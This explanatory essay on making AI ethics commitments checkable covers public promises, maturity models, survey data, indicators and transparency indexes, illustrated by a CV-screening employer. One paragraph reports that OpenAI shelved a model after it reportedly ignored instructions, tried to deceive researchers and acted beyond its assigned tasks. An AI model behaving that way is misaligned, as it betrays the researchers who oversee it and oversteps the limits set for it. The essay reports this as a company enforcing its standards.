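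There is good evidence that stated principles are vague. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a study of software practitioners, notes that ethics frameworks often lack guidance that people can act on. Wang and colleagues found it hard to say what would count as satisfactory progress on privacy or protecting children. But this vagueness is avoidable. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao (2026) examined 40,079 files of software developers' instructions to AI coding agents and found ethics-related statements, written as concrete rules, in 39.4% of them. However, these rules mostly concerned the developers' own community rather than the public, and counting them cannot show whether the agents follow them.

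When critics first complained that AI principles and promises lacked enforcement, they were mostly right. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that AI, unlike medicine, had no strong professional or legal means of holding people to its principles. The White House commitments also had no monitoring mechanism. Enforcement has since grown, though unevenly. California's law, for example, covers only the largest developers.

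Companies that could carry on as before may still change what they do. The interviews by Ali and colleagues suggest that ethics work is not always a façade, and in 2020 the legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned against "ethics bashing", the habit of dismissing all ethical work as public relations. A subtler critique applies even when companies act in good faith. Ali and colleagues cite an analysis by Metcalf, Moss and boyd of three beliefs common in technology companies: that problems have technical solutions, that talented people rise on merit, and that markets should decide. Sincere ethics staff who work within these beliefs may never ask whether the company should build the product at all.

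The claim that principles and promises delay regulation has the least evidence. Ben Wagner argued in 2018 that ethics had become the soft option for companies hoping to avoid regulation, and the motive is plausible. The White House commitments were explicitly meant to last only until regulation covered the same issues. But showing that they delayed it would require knowing what Congress would have done without them. California's case even suggests the opposite, because lawmakers there turned a voluntary practice into a legal duty. Critics of audits make a similar complaint, which they call audit washing.

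### Holding a company to its word

A public promise gives other people something to enforce, which is the best reply to the critics. Staff can quote it to a manager who wants to skip a review, and a business customer can write it into a contract. Regulators can treat a false promise as deception, even if no law required the company to make it.

US regulators have brought cases against companies over their claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers agreed to pay a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about using AI. The charges were brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, announced a settlement with IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software. The commission alleged that the company had no evidence for its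 advertised claim that the software was free of racial and gender bias.

The IntelliVision case resembles the employer's situation. If the employer advertises that a recruiter reads every CV, but its mail server has sent 1,100 more rejections than the review log contains, it has probably made a false statement. Its "commitment" to fair hiring would be much harder to challenge. Companies therefore have an unfortunate incentive to make vague promises, because precise ones are riskier, even though they are more useful to candidates.

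A company can also enforce its own standards even when this hurts its business. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

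Giving up a planned product is much better evidence than a statement of principle, because an insincere company would have little reason to do it. But this was only one decision, and OpenAI ran the tests and judged the results itself. A model that ignores instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to give it up as well. A harder test would be whether OpenAI would give up a model that customers wanted and that failed only on harm to other people. Outsiders would also need to know how many earlier models had come close to the safety threshold and gone on sale.

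### What makes a promise checkable

Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, suit the kind of company making them, and let the public verify the result. They suggest, for instance, a report on each commitment six months after signing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores safety frameworks, gives less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. The employer might apply these ideas in the following rewrite.

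| Element | Hard to check | Easier to check |
|---|---|---|
| Act | "We put people at the heart of hiring" | A recruiter reads the full CV before any rejection |
| Scope | "Our hiring process" | All applications, including those that the form's automatic filter removes |
| Strength | "We may review decisions" | "We will review every rejection" |
| Evidence | "We monitor our systems" | Yearly figures for rejections, recorded reviews, reversals and pass rates by sex |
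| Changes | New wording replaces the old | Dated versions, with every altered promise marked |
| Remedy | "We take lapses seriously" | The employer reopens any application that nobody read |

The pass rates are essential, because the employer could keep every other promise in the table without noticing a gap between men and women. Publishing them does not commit the employer to a particular result, but it lets candidates and regulators see whether the reading makes a difference.

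The employer's lawyers may well prefer the middle column, since every line in the right column could turn out to be false. Refusing to make precise public promises does not prove bad conduct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that outside auditors can verify what a company does even when it has promised little.

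## Maturity models: how they score an organisation and what the scores report

A maturity model is a scale of levels describing how developed an organisation's practices are, from none or ad hoc to complete and continuously improved. Suppose the employer fills in a questionnaire and announces that it has reached "Level 4 out of 5 for responsible AI". This level only summarises the answers, so its meaning depends on who gave them, what evidence they needed, and which ethics issues the questions covered. It sounds more exact than a promise of fair hiring, and it lets the employer compare itself with last year or with its competitors.

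### A method borrowed from software

In the 1980s the US Department of Defense often received software late, over budget and full of errors, and it wanted a way to judge contractors before hiring them. The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that the department funds, worked on the problem and in 1991 published the Capability Maturity Model for software. It has five levels:

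1. Initial: results depend on the efforts of individuals and are hard to predict.
2. Repeatable: each project has basic planning and tracking, so staff can repeat earlier successes.
3. Defined: the whole organisation follows a documented standard process.
4. Managed: the organisation measures its process and the quality of its products in numbers.
5. Optimizing: it uses those numbers to keep improving.

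Each level above the first had its own "key process areas", 18 in total, such as project planning at Level 2 and staff training at Level 3. To reach a level, an organisation had to satisfy every process area at that level and below. A company with excellent training but no control over changes to its code would therefore stay at Level 1. A trained team judged the organisation after interviewing staff and reading project documents.

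The institute had one procedure for companies that wanted to improve and another for buyers choosing a contractor. The separation makes sense because a company has reason to be frank when it is looking for its own weaknesses and reason to hide them when it is bidding for a contract.

Other fields copied the idea, including project management and, eventually, AI ethics, where the checks are weaker. Buyers usually discover bad software because it fails, but a candidate wrongly rejected by a CV screener will probably never find out. AI ethics models also tend to rely on organisations rating themselves, without the trained team.

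### Three models for responsible AI

Microsoft researchers published the Responsible AI Maturity Model in 2023, after interviews and focus groups with over 90 specialists and practitioners. In 2024, the GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators, released a roadmap for its industry. Ravit Dotan and colleagues published a model that year based on the NIST *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary US guide. The three differ most in the evidence they require.

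| | Microsoft | GSMA | Dotan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Five, from "latent" to "leading" | Four | Scores from 1 to 5 |
| Dimensions | 24, in three groups: organisational foundations, team approach, and responsible AI practice | Five: vision and values, operating model, technical controls, outside suppliers and partners, and managing change | Statements drawn from the NIST framework, which evaluators can group by topic |
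| Evidence | The team's own judgement of which description fits it | Named documents | Signs of how complete and systematic each activity is, and whose views informed it |
| Intended use | Finding a team's current level and the level it wants to reach | Helping operators see where they stand and plan the next step | Evaluating how far an organisation follows recommended practice |

Suppose the employer has a well-written procedure for reviewing rejected CVs, but its recruiters routinely skip it. The procedure would satisfy a maturity model that requires a document, even though it shows only how the review should work. A group discussion based on Microsoft's descriptions might reveal the problem if recruiters take part and feel able to admit skipping the review.

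The maturity model by Dotan and colleagues comes closest to measuring how well an organisation carries out its safeguards. Evaluators judge each activity by its coverage (how much of the recommended work the organisation does), its robustness (whether the work is regular, systematic and properly resourced) and its input diversity (whether people inside and outside the organisation informed it). For example, a hiring review isn't robust if recruiters skip it, and it scores poorly on input diversity if no candidates were consulted on its design. However, the scale doesn't show whether recruiters skip the review, so somebody has to check that separately.

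### The Stanford and Accenture model

*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) sets out both a maturity model and the exact rules for scoring it. The researchers, from Stanford University and the consultancy Accenture, criticised many earlier questionnaires for unclear scoring and undefined terms. To their credit, outsiders can work through the researchers' own model and see where it goes wrong.

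The model scores an organisation from 0 to 100 on organisational maturity and, separately, on operational maturity. Organisational maturity covers structures and processes, such as governance and training. Operational maturity covers the specific measures the organisation applies to its AI systems, such as reducing bias or red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). The model converts both scores into levels using the same brackets.

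| Level | Score | Organisational maturity | Operational maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | 0–12.5 | Little awareness and no plans | No action on the risks the organisation has identified |
| 2. Assessing | 12.5–37.5 | Aware of the need and weighing options | Few or no formal measures |
| 3. Determined | 37.5–62.5 | Basic governance in place | A few measures fully working, most ad hoc or at an early stage |
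| 4. Managed | 62.5–87.5 | Comprehensive measures, with adoption under way across the organisation | A wide range of measures fully working on all relevant systems |
| 5. Optimized | 87.5–100 | Established and forward-looking | Comprehensive, up-to-date measures, with continuous monitoring |

For the organisational score, a respondent picks one of five descriptions for each of eight components. The descriptions are worth 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 points, and the score is the average. The employer might answer as follows:

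| Component | What the employer reports | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | A framework for responsible AI, with roles across the organisation | 50 |
| Risk management | Its general risk framework, which is not specific to AI | 25 |
| Risk identification | Awareness of the risks but no structured way to find them | 25 |
| Risk mitigation | Ad hoc fixes, project by project | 25 |
| Monitoring and control | A central plan that it is now rolling out | 50 |
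| Cybersecurity | A response plan for AI-related security incidents | 75 |
| Sponsorship by leaders | A chief executive who takes full responsibility and leads the work | 75 |
| Training | One-off training for each role with AI responsibilities | 75 |
| Average | | 50 |

With 50 points, the employer is at Level 3. Moving up one step on any component adds 25 points to the total and 3.125 to the average. The employer's average would therefore rise by the same amount if its chief executive worked with regulators and other companies on responsible AI, which would raise its sponsorship score to 100, or if it got its monitoring plan fully working. Averaging also lets strong components make up for a weak one, which the Capability Maturity Model did not allow.

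The researchers list procurement as a ninth component but published no levels for it. This gap is awkward for an employer that buys its CV screener from a supplier, because the employer's most important decision may have been which product to buy.

The operational score covers only the risks that the respondent ticks as relevant to the organisation's AI, from a list that includes privacy, discrimination, reliability and transparency. The researchers then ask about measures against those risks. A measure scores 100 if it is fully in operation and 0 otherwise, and the operational score is the average across all these measures.

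### How a shorter list of risks raises the score

Suppose the employer ticks three risks, and the questionnaire lists ten measures against them. (The numbers are invented.)

| Risks the employer ticks | Measures listed | Fully in place | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 4 | 3 | | |
| Unfair bias | 3 | 1 | | |
| Opaque decisions | 3 | 0 | | |
| All three | 10 | 4 | 40 | 3 |
| Privacy only | 4 | 3 | 75 | 4 |

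With all three risks ticked, the employer scores 40 and is at Level 3. If it ticks only privacy, it scores 75 and reaches Level 4, even though its measures and the risks to candidates have not changed.

This can happen even when the employer is honest. If it has never compared the pass rates of men and women, it may believe that unfair bias is not relevant to it, and this mistake raises its score. If it later discovers the gap and adds unfair bias to its list, it will have four of seven measures in place. Its score will drop from 75 to 57 and it will fall back to Level 3, even though it has started to take the problem seriously.

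Letting organisations leave out irrelevant risks is reasonable. A company whose AI only forecasts demand for spare parts should not lose points for lacking measures against discrimination in hiring. If every organisation had to answer for every risk, the score would partly measure how many kinds of AI it used. But the model lets the person whose score is at stake decide which risks are relevant, and nobody checks the decision.

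This would be fairly easy to fix. The employer could publish the list of risks beside the score, so that readers see "75, on privacy only". It could give a written reason for each risk it leaves out, as ISO/IEC 42001 requires for excluded controls. To compare two years, it could calculate both scores on the same list. If it had counted unfair bias from the start, its score on the two risks would have been 57 in both years, instead of falling when it discovered the second risk.

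### What 1,000 companies reported in 2024

Reuel and colleagues used their model in a survey of 1,000 large organisations in February and March 2024. AI has changed so much since then that the results are best read as history, but they are still a good example of how such scores work.

Most of the organisations were at Level 4 for organisational maturity, and 9% reached Level 5. The average operational score was about 35, which is in Level 2, and only 0.8% (eight organisations out of 1,000) reached Level 5. None reached the top level on both scales, and 7% scored zero on operations, meaning they had not fully implemented any measure against the risks they had named.

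The researchers read this as a gap between planning and execution, and warned that organisations might look better prepared than they are. They are probably right about the gap, but their scoring rules exaggerate it. An organisation that is still rolling out its monitoring plan gets 50 points on the organisational scale, but if it is still rolling out its measures against bias, it gets nothing for them on the operational scale. A company whose plans and execution were both half finished would therefore score around 50 for organisation and 0 for operations.

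Organisations that named more risks tended to have lower operational scores. The researchers plausibly suggest that facing more risks makes the work more complex. Another explanation is that organisations probably deal with their most pressing risk first, so each further risk they name is likely to bring in measures they haven't finished. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Organisations more exposed to regulation also scored lower on both scales, perhaps because regulation is demanding or because it makes people more careful about what they claim.

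The same problem affects comparisons between regions. Asian organisations named 4.99 risks on average and North American ones 4.19, but average operational scores were similar across regions. If each risk comes with about the same number of measures, the Asian organisations had more measures in place for a similar score.

While 51% of respondents considered privacy a relevant risk, only 29% said the same of discrimination and fairness. For the other 71%, measures against unfair bias did not affect the operational score, so these organisations could have reached the top level with no safeguards against discrimination.

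There are also good reasons to doubt that the 1,000 organisations represent companies in general:

- The researchers excluded companies with annual revenue below about $500 million.
- They wanted companies that had identified AI risks or expected to face AI regulation within five years, which leaves out companies that had given the subject no thought.
- An outside firm recruited the respondents through LinkedIn, partnerships and other channels, and rewarded them for taking part. People interested in responsible AI were probably more likely to accept.
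- The respondents were senior executives describing their own organisations, and nobody inspected a log or a document.

The researchers acknowledge most of these limits, including that people tend to give answers that make them look good. To reduce this problem, they kept the survey anonymous and screened out careless responses. However, the published questionnaire lists the descriptions for governance and sponsorship from worst to best, so an executive could easily tell which answer would earn the most points.

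Executives may also not know the right answer. When the accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) asked senior executives to match controls to five AI-related risks, on average only 12% answered correctly. Chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%, although knowing this is part of their job. EY decided which answers were correct and sells advice on the subject, so the exact figure warrants some caution. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt scores that depend on executives' views on whether their organisation's measures are adequate.

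### Scores rise while attention to fairness falls

The more recent survey by McKinsey and Stanford HAI uses a different scale. At Level 1 an organisation has developed foundational practices, at Level 2 it is integrating them, at Level 3 it has all the necessary practices in place, and at Level 4 its practices are comprehensive, proactive and fully operational. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) labels the survey rounds 2025 and 2026, while Stanford HAI labels the same rounds 2024 and 2025. The years below follow Stanford HAI.

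Average maturity rose from 2.0 in 2024 to 2.3 in 2025. The scale runs from 1 to 4, so a score of 2.3 is 43% of the way up. All regions improved. Asia-Pacific, excluding China, scored highest at 2.5, and Latin America made the largest gain, from 1.8 to 2.2.

McKinsey carried out the newer round in December 2025 and January 2026, covering about 500 organisations. It rated them on strategy, risk management, data and technology, governance, and the control of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Only about a third of organisations reached Level 3 or higher on strategy, governance or control of agents. McKinsey added control of agents to the model for this round, so the two averages may not cover the same dimensions. If the newer average includes it, scores on the older dimensions probably rose somewhat more than the average did.

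The same survey asked which risks respondents considered relevant and which they were actively working to reduce. Stanford HAI report these shares for some of the main ones:

| Risk | Relevant, 2024 | Relevant, 2025 | Mitigated, 2024 | Mitigated, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 60% | 74% | 55% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 66% | 72% | 53% | 61% |
| Personal privacy | 60% | 54% | 46% | 44% |
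| Explainability | 40% | 36% | 26% | 23% |
| Equity and fairness | 34% | 30% | 29% | 22% |

Average maturity rose in a year when fewer organisations considered fairness relevant and fewer worked on it. Organisations may have put their effort into inaccuracy and security, which threaten the business directly, and this may have been enough to raise the average. The higher average doesn't show that rejected candidates were treated more fairly.

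The privacy figures show how the choice of issues can make a whole population of companies, as well as a single one, look better than it is. The share of organisations working to reduce privacy risk fell from 46% to 44%, yet the gap between that share and the share that saw privacy as a relevant risk shrank from 14 percentage points to 10. The gap narrowed only because the share that saw privacy as relevant fell even more.

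McKinsey also found that organisations with clear ownership of responsible AI, particularly by specialised AI governance staff or internal audit and ethics teams, averaged 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those where nobody was clearly accountable. This is partly circular, because the score includes governance, so naming an owner probably raises it directly.

McKinsey also found that organisations investing at least $25 million in responsible AI had higher maturity and were far more likely to gain materially from AI. McKinsey conclude that such investment is "a key enabler of sustained value creation". It may be, but the difference may have more to do with company size, because bigger companies generally spend more. According to Stanford HAI, 41% of organisations with revenue of at least $30 billion expected to spend at least $25 million on responsible AI, while most with revenue under $1 billion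 expected to spend less than $5 million. McKinsey also sell consulting to companies that want to get more out of AI.

### Policies on paper and controls that work

A company can have a policy without being able to enforce it. In September 2026, EY (2026) published a survey of senior AI executives and concluded that organisations' processes and controls were not keeping pace with their use of AI. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, a summary by the consultant Neely (2026), describes the respondents as 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. Of these, 98% had a formal AI governance policy, while 26% said they could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems. At least 24% therefore had a policy but could not detect such agents.

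Some companies had also bypassed their own governance processes to deploy AI faster. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that 47% of the decision-makers knew their organisation had done this. A maturity questionnaire that gives points for having such processes would miss this unless it also covered how often people bypassed them. The employer's recruitment team would be doing the same if it switched on a new version of the CV screener before the busy season and promised to do the impact assessment afterwards.

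An earlier EY poll supports this. According to *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (EY, March 2026), 52% of department-level AI initiatives had no formal approval or oversight. The poll covered technology leaders, whose companies may adopt AI faster than other businesses. But an executive who rates the whole organisation may not know about half of its departments' AI initiatives, and a system missing from the inventory can't lower the score.

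The most recent EY survey, carried out with the research firm Oxford Economics, covers 1,754 senior leaders in business and government. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 41% said their organisations let AI agents make or approve material decisions. Only 6% had what EY calls an "agentic chain of control", meaning they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them.

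EY has a commercial interest in these results because it sells assurance and risk consulting. *AI governance has entered its next phase* (Jackson and McLain, 2026) presents the September survey, and one of the paper's executive authors helps lead EY's AI assurance work in the Americas. A survey showing that companies have policies but lack working controls is good advertising for these services. The same is true of another result Neely passes on, in which 92% of companies that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review found problems.

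The figures may still be accurate. Respondents had little to gain by admitting that they could not detect rogue agents or that colleagues had bypassed the rules, so these admissions are more believable than boasts. The 92% is harder to interpret, because almost any competent review of a new system will find some problem, and companies may choose to review the deployments that worry them most. How much it matters depends on how serious the problems were and whether the companies fixed them.

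### Whether higher scores go with fewer harms

The case for maturity models rests on the assumption that organisations with better practices do less harm. There is some direct evidence for this in software. In a study published in 2000, Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter examined 30 products from one large IT company and found that higher levels on the Capability Maturity Model were associated with fewer defects. Working at higher levels took more effort, but the savings from better quality outweighed it. The study covered only one company, but it compared maturity levels with defects, which exist regardless of how the process is rated.

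The AI surveys mostly relate good practice to business results and do not offer a comparable test. EY (2025) found that respondents with real-time monitoring were 34% more likely to see improved revenue growth and 65% more likely to see better cost savings. These benefits to the company do not show that its safeguards prevent harm, since a CV screener that unfairly rejects women might also save money.

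The closest thing to a measure of harm in the surveys is the number of AI incidents that organisations report. Stanford HAI reports that average maturity in the McKinsey survey rose from 2.0 to 2.3, while the share of organisations reporting an incident stayed at 8%. Among organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%, and the share that called their response excellent fell from 28% to 18%. However, 8% of 500 organisations is only about 40, so a few answers could account for much of these changes.

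In 2025, a quarter of respondents said their responsible AI policies had reduced the number of incidents, up from 17% the year before. These answers are impressions rather than incident counts, and they are hard to reconcile with the flat 8%, though companies that were extending AI to more of their work might have had more incidents without the policies.

Reported incidents would be a poor test even with a larger sample, because better monitoring both raises the maturity score and uncovers more incidents. If the employer starts comparing pass rates by sex, it may record its first case of unfair bias in the same month its score goes up. An employer that never looks for incidents will report none. A study could therefore find that mature organisations have more incidents even if they harm fewer people.

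The surveys differ widely on how common incidents are. McKinsey's figure is 8%. Neely cites 36% from EY's September survey for incidents with material negative effects. Infosys' *Responsible AI (RAI) is not just desirable, but essential* reports 95% over two years, counting regulatory non-compliance, privacy violations and security breaches. Infosys, an IT services company, also has its own index of good practice, which only 2% of companies met. The differences in incident rates are too large to be chance and must reflect different questions, periods and samples. Anyone trying to show that maturity reduces harm could get almost any answer, depending on which definition of an incident they chose.

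A convincing study would need to measure harm independently of the organisation's own reports. To study employers, researchers could collect the maturity scores of several hundred companies and send each company pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's name. If companies with higher scores treated the pairs more equally, and company size and industry did not explain the difference, candidates would have some reason to consider a company's score. If the relationship were weak or absent, the practices might still be useful, but candidates would have little reason to care about the score.

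### The defence that models are for self-improvement

Supporters of maturity models can reply that this asks too much of the models. Microsoft's researchers offered theirs as a way for organisations to find their current level and decide where they want to be, not as proof for outsiders. A team that always overrates itself by about the same small amount can still use the model to see whether it is improving, even though its score would not be reliable evidence for outsiders.

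This defence is good but incomplete. A team that doesn't know where to start can find a reasonable next step in the descriptions of the levels. In the Stanford and Accenture model, an employer with only ad hoc fixes for AI risks can read that the next level involves building some of them into its normal development process. Discussing the score may be more useful than the score itself. If the head of recruitment puts the CV review at Level 4 and the recruiters who do it put it at Level 2, their disagreement is important information, which averaging the two answers to Level 3 would hide.

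The defence fails when the scale changes between assessments. An employer that drops unfair bias from its list of issues, or loses interest in it, will see its score rise and may conclude that it is improving. It therefore needs a stable list of issues for self-improvement as much as for public reporting, and probably a separate score for each issue. It also needs someone to check a few of the answers against logs or by redoing some of the work, as internal auditors do.

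Organisations also tend to use the scores for purposes other than the original one. Consultancies publish averages by region and industry, and managers want to know how they compare with competitors. Once a level appears in a sales pitch, a tender or an annual report, the people who fill in the questionnaire have the same reason to look good as a contractor bidding for a defence project. The Software Engineering Institute had a separate procedure for such bids, in which the evaluation team worked for the buyer. An employer that advertises a Level 4 it gave itself is using the procedure meant for self-improvement where it should use the one meant for buyers. Before relying on that level, a candidate or regulator would need to know which issues the employer counted, who answered the questions, and whether anyone outside the recruitment team had checked the answers.

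## Indicators: turning a value into something that can be checked

A maturity level can rest only on an executive's impression. An indicator is a defined measure used as a sign of whether an organisation meets a criterion. It leaves less room for impressions because somebody has to count or check something. It is hard to turn a value like "fairness" into something countable without losing its meaning.

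### From a value to a record

The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) divides this work into four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables (VCIO). For the employer that screens CVs, the four levels might be as follows.

| Level | What it does | In the CV example |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Names a general ethical concern | Fairness |
| Criterion | Defines when the system fulfils or violates the value | Suitable men and suitable women are equally likely to get past the AI |
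| Indicator | Gives a sign of whether the system meets the criterion | The share of suitable applicants that the AI rejects, by sex |
| Observable | Is what somebody actually counts or grades | Two recruiters' verdicts on 400 rejected men and 400 rejected women, drawn at random |

No level follows logically from the one above, so each step involves a new value judgement. The AI Ethics Impact Group's example is a lake whose water should be "good". A phosphate reading that suits the people who drink the water can be too low for the fish, and therefore bad for the fishers.

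Fairness in hiring has the same problem. Suppose that 40% of female applicants and 30% of male applicants are suitable, and that the AI passes 80% of suitable applicants and 10% of unsuitable ones, whatever their sex. It meets the criterion in the table, but it passes 38% of the women and 31% of the men, so it would fail a criterion of equal pass rates. In an illustration that the AI Ethics Impact Group describes as work in progress, the top grade for checking training data goes to organisations that ensure both equal pass rates and equal error rates. No useful screening system can achieve both when the share of suitable applicants differs between women and men.

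At the end of the chain is a record. An auditor would ask the employer for:

- the full list of rejections and the method used to draw the sample
- the CVs, without names, mixed with some that the AI had passed so that the recruiters could not guess its decision
- each recruiter's verdict, written down before they compared notes
- the version of the AI that made each decision
- a dated note of the gap the employer had decided to tolerate.

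Suppose the recruiters find that 20 of the 400 rejected men and 48 of the 400 rejected women were suitable. The AI rejected 3,800 men and 4,200 women in all, so it probably turned away about 190 suitable men and 504 suitable women. If everyone it passed was suitable, it rejected 14% of the suitable men and 39% of the suitable women. Staff overturned only 40 rejections, so their review caught at most about 6% of these mistakes.

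### Four things an indicator can count

Indicators differ in how close they are to the people affected. The employer might have one of each kind:

| What it counts | Indicator | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Reviewers who completed bias training | 100% | Whether they now review any differently |
| Operation | Rejections reviewed within five working days | 98% | Whether anyone read the CV |
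| System performance | Suitable applicants rejected by the AI | 14% of men, 39% of women | Whether staff corrected the mistakes |
| Outcome | Appeals that succeed | 27 of 60 | How many wrongly rejected people never appealed |

An annual report with only the top two rows would make the employer look excellent, but the bottom two suggest that its safeguard barely works. People with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so 27 successes out of 60 appeals do not mean that 45% of all rejections were wrong. Nor does the small number of appeals mean that few rejections were wrong. About 650 suitable people stayed rejected after the staff review, and at least 590 of them never appealed.

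Organisations understandably count activity, because the figures are easy to collect, available at once and dependent only on what the organisation does. They can also give early warning, since a fall in training to 40% could point to a problem before any appeals came in. But these figures are weak evidence on their own. The AI Ethics Impact Group warn that requirements covering only process encourage "fig leaf behaviour", particularly from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments. Yet most of the group's own sample indicators for justice are about whether somebody carried out a review or set up a procedure, so the employer could score well on many of them while its AI rejected 39% of suitable women.

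### What makes an indicator usable

A usable indicator needs a precise definition. "Error rate by sex" could mean the share of rejections that were wrong, which is 5% for men and 12% for women, or the share of suitable applicants that the AI rejected, which is 14% for men and 39% for women. Both readings are correct, but an employer that can choose after seeing the results will probably publish the first pair.

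It also needs a data source that covers every case. The employer's 98% comes from a log with 8,000 entries, of which 7,840 were on time. If the mail server sent 9,100 rejections, as in the earlier example, the true figure is 86%.

The employer should fix the threshold in advance. If it decides in January to suspend the AI whenever the gap in wrongful rejections exceeds three percentage points, then a gap of seven points in June means suspending it. If it waits until June to decide, it can call ten points acceptable. How strict the limit should be depends on the use. The AI Ethics Impact Group would look at how badly a decision could harm people and how much they depend on it. The sample also has to be large enough to distinguish a real gap from chance. Chance alone would produce a gap of seven points about one time in five with 50 people in each group, but less than one time in a thousand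 with 400.

Different assessors should reach the same result, but a high rate of agreement can be misleading. If two recruiters each call 9% of the rejected CVs suitable, they will agree on about 84% of them even if they pick at random, because both call nearly all of them unsuitable. An auditor therefore needs to know how far their agreement exceeds the level expected by chance.

Of the qualities an indicator needs, organisations probably most often lack evidence of a link to the harm. The employer assumes that prompt reviews protect candidates. It could test this by comparing its recruitment teams. If the fastest teams let through the most wrongful rejections, a rise from 98% to 99% would suggest that candidates are less protected.

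### Combining several scores into one

Suppose the employer scores 90 for training, 90 for prompt review and 20 for equal error rates. The average is about 67, which seems passable. A weakest-link rule, which takes the lowest score as the overall score, gives 20.

Weighting lets the employer get almost any figure in between, or higher. If training and review count for 45% each and error rates for 10%, the total is 83. If error rates count for 60% and the others for 20% each, it is 48. Equal weights are also a choice, and an employer that uses them can still raise the total by adding indicators on the subjects it does well in.

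The AI Ethics Impact Group propose a label, modelled on the energy efficiency label, with a grade from A to G for each of six values. They considered combining many observables into one grade by averaging, as schools do with marks, or by setting minimum requirements. Water quality ratings use minimum requirements, so a bad phosphate level lowers the rating however good the salt level is. The group recommend minimum requirements because they regard every indicator as necessary. If a company checks its system for bias but does nothing about what it finds, the effect is the same as if it had never checked, but an average would still give it credit for the check.

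A weakest-link rule also has drawbacks. It gives 20 to an employer with scores of 90, 90 and 20 and to one with 20, 20 and 20. One faulty measurement can decide the result. As the AI Ethics Impact Group admit, a company also has little reason to improve anything except its worst score. They suggest adding a plus sign to the grade for companies that exceed the minimum on several indicators. It may be simpler to publish the separate scores beside the total, so that readers can see which scores produced it.

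### Outsiders scoring companies

So far the employer has chosen its own indicators. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a rare case of outsiders choosing indicators and applying them to a whole industry over several years. A foundation model is a large AI model that companies adapt for many different products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators: 34 on what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 on the model and its release; and 36 on its use and effects. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer.

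The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote reports on their own practices, half as many as the year before, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources. Two researchers then separately gave each company one point or none on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions, well above what chance would produce. The companies could then reply, and the average score rose by 9.7 points after they clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures.

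Scorers can agree on how to score a document and still miss other relevant documents. For the six companies that wrote no report, an AI agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and the researchers found information that the agent had missed on eight. The researchers combined the two searches, but a company can still score zero on an indicator because neither search found the right page.

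IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. As in the CV example, the detailed results show more evidence of what companies did than of whether it worked. Eight of the 13 companies listed the mitigations they had built into their models. Five matched them to particular risks, and only three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published evaluations of how well the mitigations worked. None published enough for outsiders to repeat the evaluation.

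Every indicator counts for one point, so companies with similar totals can differ widely. DeepSeek scored 32 and OpenAI 35, but DeepSeek earned 44% of the points on computing power and none on monitoring after release, while OpenAI earned none on computing power and 71% on monitoring. A customer worried about misuse should not treat them as equals. The researchers also report results for 15 major topics. If each company were scored by its lowest topic result, 11 of the 13 would score zero.

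The researchers also award a point if a company says it lacks the information and names the party that holds it, so a point does not always mean that the public learned much. This probably explains how Writer, which sells AI to businesses, earned 100% on usage data although no company published detailed figures on how much people use its main model. The rule is fair to Writer, which cannot publish what it doesn't know, but it makes the score harder to interpret. The index also measures only disclosure, and nobody has shown that companies with higher scores do less harm.

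### Why the average fell from 58 to 40

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. The published scores show that most of the fall came from a change in which companies the researchers scored. Stanford HAI reports the fall as companies becoming less transparent, which is partly right.

| Companies | Average, 2024 | Average, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All those scored that year | 58 | 41 |
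| The nine scored in both years | 55 | 49 |
| The five scored only in 2024 | about 63 | |
| The four scored only in 2025 | | 21.5 |

Scores for the nine companies in both editions fell by about six points on average, roughly a third of the overall drop. The rest came from replacing five fairly open companies with Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. Changes varied widely among the nine. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14.

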